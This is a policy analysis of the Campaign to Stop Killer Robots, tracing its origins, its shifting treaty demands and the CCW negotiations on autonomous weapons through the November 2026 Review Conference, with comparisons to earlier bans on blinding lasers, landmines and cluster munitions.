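# The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots as a test of early AI advocacy

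## The campaign, the weapons and what a test would measure

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants states to adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The coalition launched in London in April 2013 and is now called Stop Killer Robots. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 the states parties agreed to work on an instrument for another two years, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

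The CCW adopts only what no state party objects to, so a single state can block what a majority wants, as Human Rights Watch complained in *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020). Since 2017 the talks have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every CCW state. A Review Conference meets about every five years and can open negotiations on a new protocol. Such a protocol would be a binding instrument, which creates legal duties for the states that join it, unlike a declaration, a set of principles or a General Assembly resolution. Diplomats in Geneva call the weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, while campaigners call them "killer robots".

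### Which weapons count

People on both sides of the argument use much the same definition. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, observed that the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch had both endorsed it, and then adopted it himself (*Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, 2013). In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament, Watts quotes nearly identical words from Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons.

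The Israeli-made Harpy meets the definition. It is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area and dives onto a target when it finds one. Harpy can fly for up to nine hours, searching for radar transmitters, and it attacks them without human supervision, according to CEPA, a policy institute. The crew that launches it chooses the area and the kind of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar or the moment of the strike. CEPA hesitates to call Harpy fully autonomous because it cannot learn or alter its own rules. But the definition above depends on who picks the target, and a fairly simple machine can do that. The AI researcher Stuart Russell makes the same point in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, when he notes that the programmers who write a chess program do not decide its moves.

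Remotely piloted drones like those the United States has flown since the early 2000s do not meet the definition. The operator may be thousands of kilometres away but still watches the video, selects the target and decides to fire. Heyns called this having a human "in the loop", which Harpy does not have.

Supervised autonomy, in which a human "on the loop" can override the machine, falls between the two. Heyns doubted that the override is always meaningful, since the machine may decide in nanoseconds on information its supervisor cannot see. Many missile defences work this way. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017) summarises a survey of existing systems by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The survey found that most systems able to acquire and engage targets autonomously were defensive, and that loitering weapons were the only offensive type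 known to do so. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* reported that the Campaign told critics its ban would leave antimissile systems alone. So even in its early years, the Campaign was seeking a "pre-emptive" ban on a category of weapons that already existed, and it did not want to ban all of them.

### From a few scholars to a coalition

The idea of banning autonomous weapons is older than the Campaign. Mark Gubrud, a physicist, recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* that he thought of it after a US Navy air defence system shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He was an intern at the Federation of American Scientists, looking for ways to control the arms that nanotechnology might bring. A ban on machines deciding to kill was one of his first proposals, but people mostly stared at him. In 2004 he and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann wrote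 in an article that autonomous "killer robots" should be prohibited. In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, called in the Guardian for international legislation and a code of ethics. The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007) excerpts his article.

In September 2009 Altmann and Sharkey met in Sheffield with the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, and the four founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). According to the founders' own history, *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013), autonomous weapons had figured in US military roadmaps since the early 2000s, but governments were not discussing them with one another. ICRAC's first request was modest. Its *Mission Statement* (2009) urged the international community to begin discussing arms control for military robots, with proposals including a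 ban on autonomous ones, limits on remotely operated systems and a ban on robot weapons in space. A workshop in Berlin the next year produced a firmer text, which 21 participants signed. Others disagreed with it over both political strategy and ethics.

NGOs helped the scholars turn this into a campaign. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a small British NGO, approached them. He had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch got in touch in February 2012, and Article 36 publicly called for a ban the next month. Representatives of seven NGOs set up the coalition in New York on 19 October 2012. In November, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report on the legal case against the weapons, and within days the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09.

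When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly on 23 April 2013, it had a steering committee of nine NGOs, and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was its coordinator. The spokespeople listed in its launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), included Jody Williams, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize for the landmine campaign, and several people who had worked on the cluster munitions treaty. These were experienced disarmament campaigners taking up a new weapon, joined by a few roboticists and philosophers. The campaign is therefore an imperfect guide to what an inexperienced group of AI researchers could have done in 2013.

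Heyns had finished his UN report two weeks before the launch. He asked every state to halt the testing, production, transfer, deployment and use of the weapons until there was an international framework for them. This moratorium would be less than a ban, and he left open what the framework should contain. He argued that people know too little about a technology's risks to design good rules before it exists, but that vested interests may prevent any rules once it does. He thought 2013 might be the best time to act. States debated his report at the Human Rights Council on 30 May, the first time they had discussed the weapons in an international forum, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013). That November, the CCW's members agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May.

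### What the Campaign asked for

At its launch, the Campaign demanded a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, through both a treaty and national laws. It gave four main reasons. Machines lack the judgement that the laws of war require, for instance to tell a civilian from a soldier or to weigh civilian harm against military gain. Nobody would clearly be legally responsible for what the weapons did. States would race to build them. Leaders who risked fewer of their own soldiers might go to war more readily.

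The wording stayed the same for years. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) was still asking CCW delegates for a ban on development, production and use, and in October 2020 its *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee* (2020) still used the word "preemptively". By November 2021 the coalition was instead asking governments to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), a guide for policy makers, set out this two-tier approach. In its *SKR Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024), the coalition credited the CCW talks with a broad understanding among states that regulation would have to take this form.

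The current version of the treaty would cover every weapon that detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor data, without an immediate human command. Among these, Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, such as a system with no limit on where or how long it operates, and any system that targets people, even under human control. All others would remain legal, subject to rules on design and use. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the laws of war, favours a similar scheme and says the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons (*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, June 2026). Harpy would probably stay legal because it targets radars and its users set the area and loitering time beforehand, though there are often people next to a radar.

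The new proposal is partly a retreat. It drops the word "comprehensive", and also "pre-emptive", which would be hard to defend now that the ICRC describes the weapons as already in use. But the 2013 ban was never meant to cover missile defences, and the new proposal would regulate systems that the old one ignored. Its prohibition on targeting people, with or without human control, also goes further than the Campaign's demand at launch. It would seem fair to count a two-tier treaty with real prohibitions as a success for the Campaign, while a treaty with only the regulations would be much less than it has ever asked for.

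Both versions depend on the phrase "meaningful human control", the standard that people must retain real control over each use of force. Article 36 coined the phrase, and its *Killer Robots* (2013) proposed a positive duty in international law to keep individual attacks under such control, with the ban as one part of that duty. Moyes (2016) recounts in *Key elements of meaningful human control* how the phrase then spread to publications and to states' speeches at the CCW. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so that one speaker might mean control over a weapon system as a whole and another control over its critical functions. A commander who can switch a swarm on and off controls the system as a whole, but may have no control over any single strike. States that endorse "human control" in a speech have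 not necessarily endorsed Stop Killer Robots' current standard, which asks that users understand both how the weapon works and the setting in which they use it, well enough to predict its effects.

The coalition grew a great deal while its demand shifted. It reported more than 60 member NGOs in April 2018 and more than 130 in 60 countries by November 2019 (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2019). Science for Peace's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2020) gave 160 in 66 countries in May 2020. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported more than 270 in over 70 countries in February 2026, and Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* now gives more than 300, including academic partners. These figures, which all come from the coalition, show that the cause appealed to other NGOs, but they don't show that it influenced any defence ministry.

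### Why the case interests people in AI safety

The early AI safety community was a loose group of researchers and funders who worried that very capable AI systems might escape human control. In the low-salience period, the years before about 2023 when AI policy drew little public or political attention, most of them worked on research and ideas rather than political campaigns. People still argue over whether that choice was wise or wasted a decade, but they have little evidence to go on because hardly anyone ran a long campaign on AI in those years. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was an exception, with a clear demand and a UN forum in which to press it. It also had ties to the AI safety community. Human Rights Watch wrote to Russell, later a prominent voice on AI safety, for support in February 2013, and he first replied by suggesting a professional code of conduct for computer scientists.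 In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an NGO concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter on AI safety in January and one against autonomous weapons in July, as Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* noted at the time. The institute later helped to pay for *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell devised about swarms of tiny armed drones.

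### Three grades of result

ICRAC's history shows how much a judgment of success depends on the goal chosen. In May 2014, just after the first CCW meeting on the weapons, Sharkey (2014), in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, announced that the committee had achieved the first part of what it set out to do, which was to get a discussion started. Two months later the members adopted a new mission, a legally binding treaty (Sauer (2014), in *ICRAC's new mission statement*), and they had barely begun to work towards it.

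It helps, then, to keep three grades of result apart:

- **Binding law:** a treaty or protocol that prohibits or restricts autonomous weapons for the states that join it.
- **Non-binding texts and continuing talks:** guiding principles, declarations, codes of conduct and resolutions, together with the renewal of the talks themselves.
- **Changed conduct:** an army or a company builds, buys, sells or uses these weapons differently from how it otherwise would have.

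Heyns drew a similar distinction in 2013 between treaty restrictions, "soft law" and self-regulation by states. The Campaign has little patience with anything short of law; in February 2026 it dismissed the expected outcome of a summit on military AI as "unenforceable guidelines". But a treaty, though legally binding, might change less on the battlefield than one army's internal rule if the main military powers refuse to join it.

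Changed conduct is the hardest of the three to establish, as Directive 3000.09 shows. Heyns commended the directive as a form of moratorium because it barred the development and fielding of autonomous weapons unless officials followed certain procedures. Gubrud, writing in IEEE Spectrum, read it as permission to go ahead, with a vague standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of the requirement of human control he favored. Resolving that disagreement requires looking at what the Pentagon went on to build and field. The cause of any change would also have to be established. The directive came out five months before the Campaign's launch and only days after *Losing Humanity*, so neither is likely to have produced it.

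The evidence is stronger for some of the three grades than for others. Diplomatic documents show whether binding law exists and include the full text of non-binding agreements, but they give little evidence of why a government agreed to something and none of what its army does. Earlier weapons bans give some idea of how long binding law takes and what helps bring it about, but there are few of them and they cover quite different weapons. Evidence of the Campaign's own contribution has to come from academic studies and participants' memories. Altmann, Gubrud and Russell are all advocates, so their accounts are good evidence of who met whom and when, but weaker evidence of who deserves the credit.

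Polls and survey experiments measure what the public thinks, or how opinions move when the question changes. Public opposition indicates how much support the Campaign had to draw on, but it is not a result in any of the three grades. Only the behaviour of armies and companies is direct evidence of changed conduct, and much of it is secret. Public information often does not establish how far a human was involved in a given attack, as A News noted in its account of the 2026 conference. Analogies with advanced AI can help judge whether the Campaign's score is a guide to what a different campaign could have achieved, but they cannot add to that score in any grade.

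## The diplomatic record from 2013 to November 2026

Since November 2013, the parties to the CCW have agreed on a series of mandates for work on autonomous weapons, but never on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A mandate is the sentence or two in which states define what a working body may do. Much of the diplomatic record consists of small differences between these mandates. Diplomats argue over the wording at length because a body that may only "discuss" a subject does not have to reach a conclusion.

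### From questions to elements

The 2013 mandate was the lightest. States only asked experts to meet informally "to discuss the questions" raised by the new technology, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and reported to the annual meetings of the states parties. In 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts to build on that work. The Group has to adopt its reports by consensus, so from 2017 on states had to negotiate the text.

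In August 2018, delegates from 88 states met for a week, missed their deadline and approved a report at 1.15 in the morning on an unofficial sixth day, according to UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*. The report's only recommendation was to continue exploring "options for an outcome". UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN and belongs to the Campaign, blamed a minority of states. According to campaigners, most of the others wanted to move to treaty talks.

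The next year the states parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in war) applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding and largely restate duties that states already had, which is probably why Russia and the United States could accept them.

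At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any advance towards binding measures (The Japan Times, 2021). In its press release *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority that included the United States and Russia of using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage". Jones (2021), writing for the coalition, was already looking forward to work on a treaty outside the CCW, the route that supporters of the landmine ban had taken. The conference did renew the talks, telling the Group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in United Nations, 2022).

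In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC jointly called for a legal instrument by 2026. A month later the states parties gave the Group three more years, with ten days of meetings in each, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing for diplomats, described this as "a carefully crafted formula". It allowed states that wanted a treaty to regard the elements as a first draft of one, and opponents to regard them as the finished product. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), Stop Killer Robots complained that the CCW had settled for the lowest common denominator and tied itself to it until 2026.

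| Decision | What states agreed to do | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Annual meeting, 2013 | Hold an informal expert meeting "to discuss the questions" | Three meetings, 2014 to 2016 |
| Fifth Review Conference, 2016 | Set up the Group of Governmental Experts | Regular sessions, and eleven guiding principles in 2019 |
| Sixth Review Conference, 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | A further report in 2023 |
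| Annual meeting, 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" | The report of September 2026 |
| Seventh Review Conference, 2026 | "Elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend its legal nature | Due by 2028 |

### What one objection does to a text

If most states want a treaty and three do not, the majority would win a vote. Under the consensus rule, it needs the assent of those three even to begin, so the mandate leaves out the word "treaty". The chair then combines proposals from every side into a single provisional draft. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the elements, opened with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state can therefore leave a clause unchallenged for two years and still reject it in the last week.

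As the deadline approaches, the chair focuses less on which wording most delegations prefer and more on which wording somebody will refuse. The majority must then choose between a weaker text and no text. If the talks collapse, governments content without a treaty lose little, but those that want one lose years of work, so they accept the weaker text. That text then goes to a Review Conference, which also decides by consensus, and bargaining starts again from there.

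Even some states that want more from the CCW defend it. In September 2026, South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but warned against taking the talks to another forum. South Korea stressed the importance of keeping "all major states" in the process. Both statements are in the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Anything the Group adopts has the assent of Russia, the United States, China and India. A treaty written without those countries might have much stronger terms, but it would not bind them.

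### The report of September 2026

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, gave it a first draft of the elements in 2024. Some of the strongest language was removed before the final session began. The December 2025 draft still limited the use of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, but that limit had disappeared by the July draft. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to restore the limit and gave the example of a civilian bus that soldiers have borrowed. The bus becomes a military objective only through its use, and by the time a weapon strikes it the passengers may be civilians again.

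Even before the last week of talks, that draft also lacked a ban on weapons that target people, a central demand of both the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots. The ICRC still considered the draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations and urged states to preserve the rest. In March, Belgium had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

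On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch presented a revised version and explained his changes, according to a machine transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had deleted one paragraph because some delegations would not accept the word "shall" in it, since that is how treaties are worded, and changing it to "should" risked making existing obligations look optional. He suggested that the paragraph might return in future negotiations. Its number suggests that it was one of the four paragraphs of prohibitions that the ICRC had asked states to keep, and Austria said that it had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

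Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but accepted it. Canada and France were ready to accept the whole text as it stood, and Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward. Russia and the United States wanted more changes. The American delegate described the remaining work as largely technical, saying the text should state legal principles accurately and not present anything else as law. In den Bosch agreed that they had to get the law right, but added "pas trop de zèle" (not too much zeal).

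On the last day, however, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. The UN's cameras were off, and civil society observers had to leave. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair proposed in a late formal session to "stop the clock", a convention that lets a meeting run past midnight while officially remaining on its final day. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

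| What went | When | At whose insistence |
|---|---|---|
| The limit to military objectives by nature | Between December 2025 and July 2026 | No state named |
| A paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing | 3 September, by the chair | "Some delegations" that rejected "shall" |
| Predictability and reliability | Final day | United States and Russia |
| Human review of targets that AI has identified | Final day | United States and Russia |
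| Ethical considerations | Final day | United States and Russia |
| Explainability and traceability | Final session | States including the United States and Russia |
| References to design and development | Final session | States including the United States and Russia |
| International law in general, narrowed to international humanitarian law | Final session | States including the United States and Russia |
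| Some practical guidance on exercising human control | Final session | No state named |

The names in the right-hand column come from Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, and from the Post, which relied on documents and on three people familiar with the closed talks. The official record supports the list of cuts but is less specific about who wanted them. At the preparatory meeting the following week, Austria said that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama listed ethical considerations and practical guidance on human control among the gaps.

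Read strictly, the clause on human review would have ruled out autonomous weapons, since a person who checks every target before the attack is in effect selecting it. A state that meant to field such weapons could hardly have agreed. The objection to "predictability" and related terms was a legal one, and more respectable. The ICRC valued the terms because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will strike cannot keep the attack within the law. But in den Bosch had acknowledged on the Thursday that some delegations did not regard certain terms in the draft as agreed concepts of humanitarian law, and he was very likely referring to these. He kept them that day and added a clarification, but they were gone from the draft by Saturday.

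Narrowing the text to international humanitarian law drops human rights law, which is stricter about killing. The change matters mostly outside war. The ICRC had warned that police forces might acquire weapons built to target people, and human rights law lets police use lethal force only as a last resort.

A good deal survived in the report, which affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. It prohibits systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law and includes measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. It also contains a "characterization" of the weapons, which the American delegate said had long eluded the Group. Before the adoption, in den Bosch put on record his understanding that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended it for. A weapon may fall outside the characterization if the people planning an attack have picked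 out the particular formation it strikes, but it falls inside if they have specified only a class of targets and the system chooses among them. On that reading Harpy, which its crew sends to look for any radar of a given kind, is a lethal autonomous weapon system for the purposes of the CCW.

States agreed on the report's wording but disagreed about its force. Turkey joined the consensus only after making a long statement for the record. It understood every "must" in the text as restating duties a state already had, so that a state outside a treaty (Turkey has not joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions) took on no new duties. It also said that the Group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument. Austria called for a negotiating mandate on the basis of the same report.

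The Group sent the report to the Review Conference and recommended that states endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus what the Group should do next.

### Who counts as a supporter

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show which positions states take when no single state can block the result. However, the Assembly cannot instruct the CCW. A draft resolution goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, and then to the full Assembly some weeks later. Totals differ between the two votes partly because some delegations miss one. In 2024, Botswana, Grenada and three other states added their support in the full Assembly vote, as *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains.

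The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the weapons in December 2023, with 152 votes in favour. The next resolution passed in committee by 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024) and in the full Assembly that December by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'*, 2025). In November 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, by Stop Killer Robots' count, and in December the full Assembly voted 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). In October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5 with 9 abstentions (AFP in The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*).

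Support hardly changed over those years, but the resolutions became more demanding. The 2024 resolution arranged two days of talks in New York, which 96 countries attended in May 2025, and the 2026 resolution called for negotiations. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against in 2024, but by October 2026 the United States and Israel had joined them. China, which abstained in 2026, maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity", in the words of the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde.

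Campaigners and journalists cite several other totals that are easy to confuse, but each is the number of states that took a different action.

| Number of states | What they had done |
|---|---|
| 163 | Voted in the First Committee in October 2026 for negotiations on an instrument |
| More than 120 | Supported calls for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others (Human Rights Watch, May 2025) |
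| About 100 | Pressed for binding rules at the time of the November 2026 conference (press estimates) |
| 76, of which 70 are CCW parties | Said they supported moving to negotiations after the Group's work (September 2026) |
| 42 | Joined a statement of readiness to negotiate in September 2025 |
| 7 | Put forward the proposal for negotiations in November 2026 |

Voting for a resolution is the least demanding of these acts. The 163 governments that voted yes asked for negotiations on "an instrument", which can be non-binding, so a government could vote yes without wanting a treaty. The figure of about 100 comes from the press. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries had pushed for quick adoption of binding rules, while the Guardian put the number at over 100.

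The count of 70 is the best measure for the CCW itself, because only CCW parties take part in the decision. The number rose quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) welcomed the statement by 42 states in September 2025, and Stop Killer Robots counted 66 CCW parties in August 2026 and 70 by the end of the session. Those 70 are a majority of the 128 parties, but the other 58 had not declared themselves ready, a much larger group than the "handful" of military powers that campaigners usually blame.

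### The Seventh Review Conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went to Geneva in November 2026 to propose negotiations on rules that would prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. They wanted a treaty within a year, according to Guardian reporting relayed in RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* ("Russia did not withdraw its objections"). Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for the same timetable in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

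The United States proposed non-binding guidelines that would take five years to draft, according to an NPR report cited in International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. In September its delegate had already asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch dismissed the five-year timeline, pointing out that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

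Russia's position had not changed. It told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers weapons with AI, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepted that humans should control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how. It also wanted the Group to continue as a forum for discussion. Israel said less in public, but it voted against the October resolution, and NPR listed it with the United States and Russia as an opponent of binding rules. Human Rights Watch has long named Israel and India among the states that blocked earlier treaty proposals.

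Accounts differ on where the large European states stood. NPR put France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The Guardian put them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which preferred a non-binding agreement. France's own statement in September is consistent with both accounts. France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate "a future instrument", but was ready to work towards whatever mandate everyone could accept. The Guardian also counted China and Iran, which had both abstained in New York a month earlier, among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to.

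The conference stalled on its first morning, 16 November, when Russia blocked the adoption of an agenda because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and NGOs, take part in the debate. According to the German news agency DPA, Russia wanted them to speak only at the end of the session, and no other state backed it. Conference president Julien Thöni of Switzerland adjourned the meeting for informal consultations, and six hours later he was still looking for a way out of the "procedural impasse". The Russian representative promised "full, positive and constructive support".

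States spent much of the week in informal, private talks. Once the dispute about observers had eased, Russia asked for many changes to the wording of the final document, according to Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026). Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the talks, while the American delegation wanted a statement everyone could accept.

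The delegates were still negotiating on Friday night, in a smaller room upstairs because technicians were preparing their hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship match. AFP's account of the evening, in HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, describes a draft deal, seen by the agency, to launch negotiations on a "framework protocol". The protocol would mostly have codified the humanitarian law that already applies to autonomous weapons, with further rules "where appropriate". This was much less than the prohibitions Stop Killer Robots wants, but the negotiations would have been on binding law.

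The final agreement, early on Saturday 21 November, was weaker. States undertook to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. They will do so by consensus. Thöni said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Group is to recommend the instrument's legal nature, which could be a binding protocol, A News reported.

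### Disagreement over the outcome

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could also see the glass as half empty. Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. But she argued that they now had a mandate to produce something within two years, and that the path to a binding treaty was "still open; it's not closed". She urged them to start on Monday. Thöni was more cheerful, saying that the CCW had agreed to begin elaborating an international instrument after more than ten years of discussion. He expected the work to establish which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate.

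The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity, and it reminded governments of the 163 votes in New York. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, argued that delay endangers civilians because armies are already deploying the technology. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, said states had decided it was enough to talk about the issue for a fourteenth year.

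The wording gives Nakamitsu and Thöni some support. In 2021 states agreed to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 to formulate "elements of an instrument", and in 2026 to elaborate the instrument itself. The Group now has to decide whether the instrument should be binding, a question it was not to prejudge under the 2023 mandate. The two-year timeframe is also closer to the one year that campaigners wanted than to the five that the United States wanted.

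Most of this depends on a recommendation that any single party can block, though, and Turkey and Russia are both on record opposing a binding instrument. A "recommendation on legal nature" could end up saying only that views differ. Until the Group produces something firmer, the November agreement belongs with the non-binding texts and continuing talks. It is better than its predecessors, but it is not the law the Campaign has sought since 2013.

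A Review Conference is supposed to examine how states are carrying out the convention and its existing protocols. Neither side emphasized that this had not been done, but Nakamitsu was disappointed that the procedural disputes had prevented it at a time of more wars and more civilian casualties.

### Motives behind the record

Thirteen years of meetings have produced no binding instrument, but the agreed text has become far more specific. The 2019 guiding principles were a short list of general statements. The 2026 report contains prohibitions, a working characterization of the weapons, and paragraphs on human control and accountability. A future treaty could start from the report's text.

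These papers are much less clear about why governments acted as they did. The United States said it revised the September text for legal accuracy, and Russia says that existing law is enough. Either explanation may be sincere or a pretext for protecting a weapons programme, and a diplomat would use the same words in both cases.

The consensus rule also hides part of the opposition, because when one state objects openly, others that agree with it can stay quiet and let it take the blame. A diplomat told AFP on the last day that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. But Thöni spoke afterwards of "some delegations", and the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent". If Meyer was right, another state might have objected openly had Russia changed its mind.

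The transcripts don't establish the Campaign's own influence either. "Human control" appears in the 2026 report, and Article 36 promoted a version of the phrase in 2013, but military lawyers had their own reasons to want commanders in charge of their weapons.

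## Comparison with the bans on landmines, blinding lasers and cluster munitions

Since 1995, states have banned blinding lasers, antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions, each time after pressure from humanitarian organisations. Veterans of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns helped to build the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and reused many of the methods that had worked before. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), Rosert and Sauer compared the campaigns and concluded that some of these methods did not suit autonomous weapons. Sauer belongs to ICRAC, so the criticism comes partly from inside the movement.

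They divide a campaign's strategy into three groups of components. The issue-related components concern how campaigners describe a weapon. A description works best if it is simple, concrete and emotional, and if it ties the weapon to something people already condemn, which scholars call "grafting". Opponents of cluster munitions did this by calling them "de facto landmines".

The actor-related components involve winning people over. NGOs lobby officials, shame governments and form coalitions with friendly states. They also need the support of "gatekeepers", the few large organisations whose interest in a weapon tends to decide whether it gets a serious campaign. In this field, the gatekeepers are Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. The institution-related components concern where states negotiate and by what rules. Campaigners can choose a forum, try to reform it, or move the negotiation elsewhere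 (a "venue shift").

Rosert and Sauer found little wrong with the Campaign's actor-related work, since it had gatekeepers, experienced lobbyists and a large coalition, as its predecessors did. But it described autonomous weapons as a category of weapon that could not distinguish civilians from soldiers, much as earlier campaigners had described mines. It was also starting to consider leaving the CCW, as those campaigners had done, though it had much weaker backing from governments.

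| Weapon | Evidence of harm | Leading states | Forum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Medical evidence about a familiar injury | Sweden and France, later the United States | Inside the CCW | Protocol, 1995 |
| Landmines | Data from field hospitals, photographs of victims | Canada | Outside the CCW, two-thirds vote possible | Treaty, 1997 |
| Cluster munitions | Likeness to landmines | Norway | Outside the CCW, two-thirds vote possible | Convention, 2008 |
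| Autonomous weapons | Few casualties that anyone can trace to autonomy | Seven states with a joint proposal in 2026 | Inside the CCW | No treaty by November 2026 |

### How states came to ban the three weapons

Blinding lasers are the closest precedent, because states banned them before armies had widely adopted them. Armies had been interested in lasers since the 1960s for measuring distances, guiding munitions and burning out the optical sensors of armoured vehicles. A beam that can burn out a sensor can also blind the crew. When diplomats first discussed blinding lasers in the 1970s, they grouped them with other future weapons, and the issue seemed less urgent than napalm, which had already done terrible damage. Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986, when the technology was more advanced, and treated blinding lasers as a separate issue.

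The ICRC took up the issue of blinding lasers in 1989 and relied on expertise more than publicity. By 1991 it had held four expert meetings on the technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects. It had to overcome the view that blinding a soldier is kinder than killing one. Proponents of a ban replied that the injury is permanent, that no prosthesis helps, and that anyone can imagine going blind. Human Rights Watch joined the effort, and France and Sweden got the subject onto the agenda of the CCW's first Review Conference.

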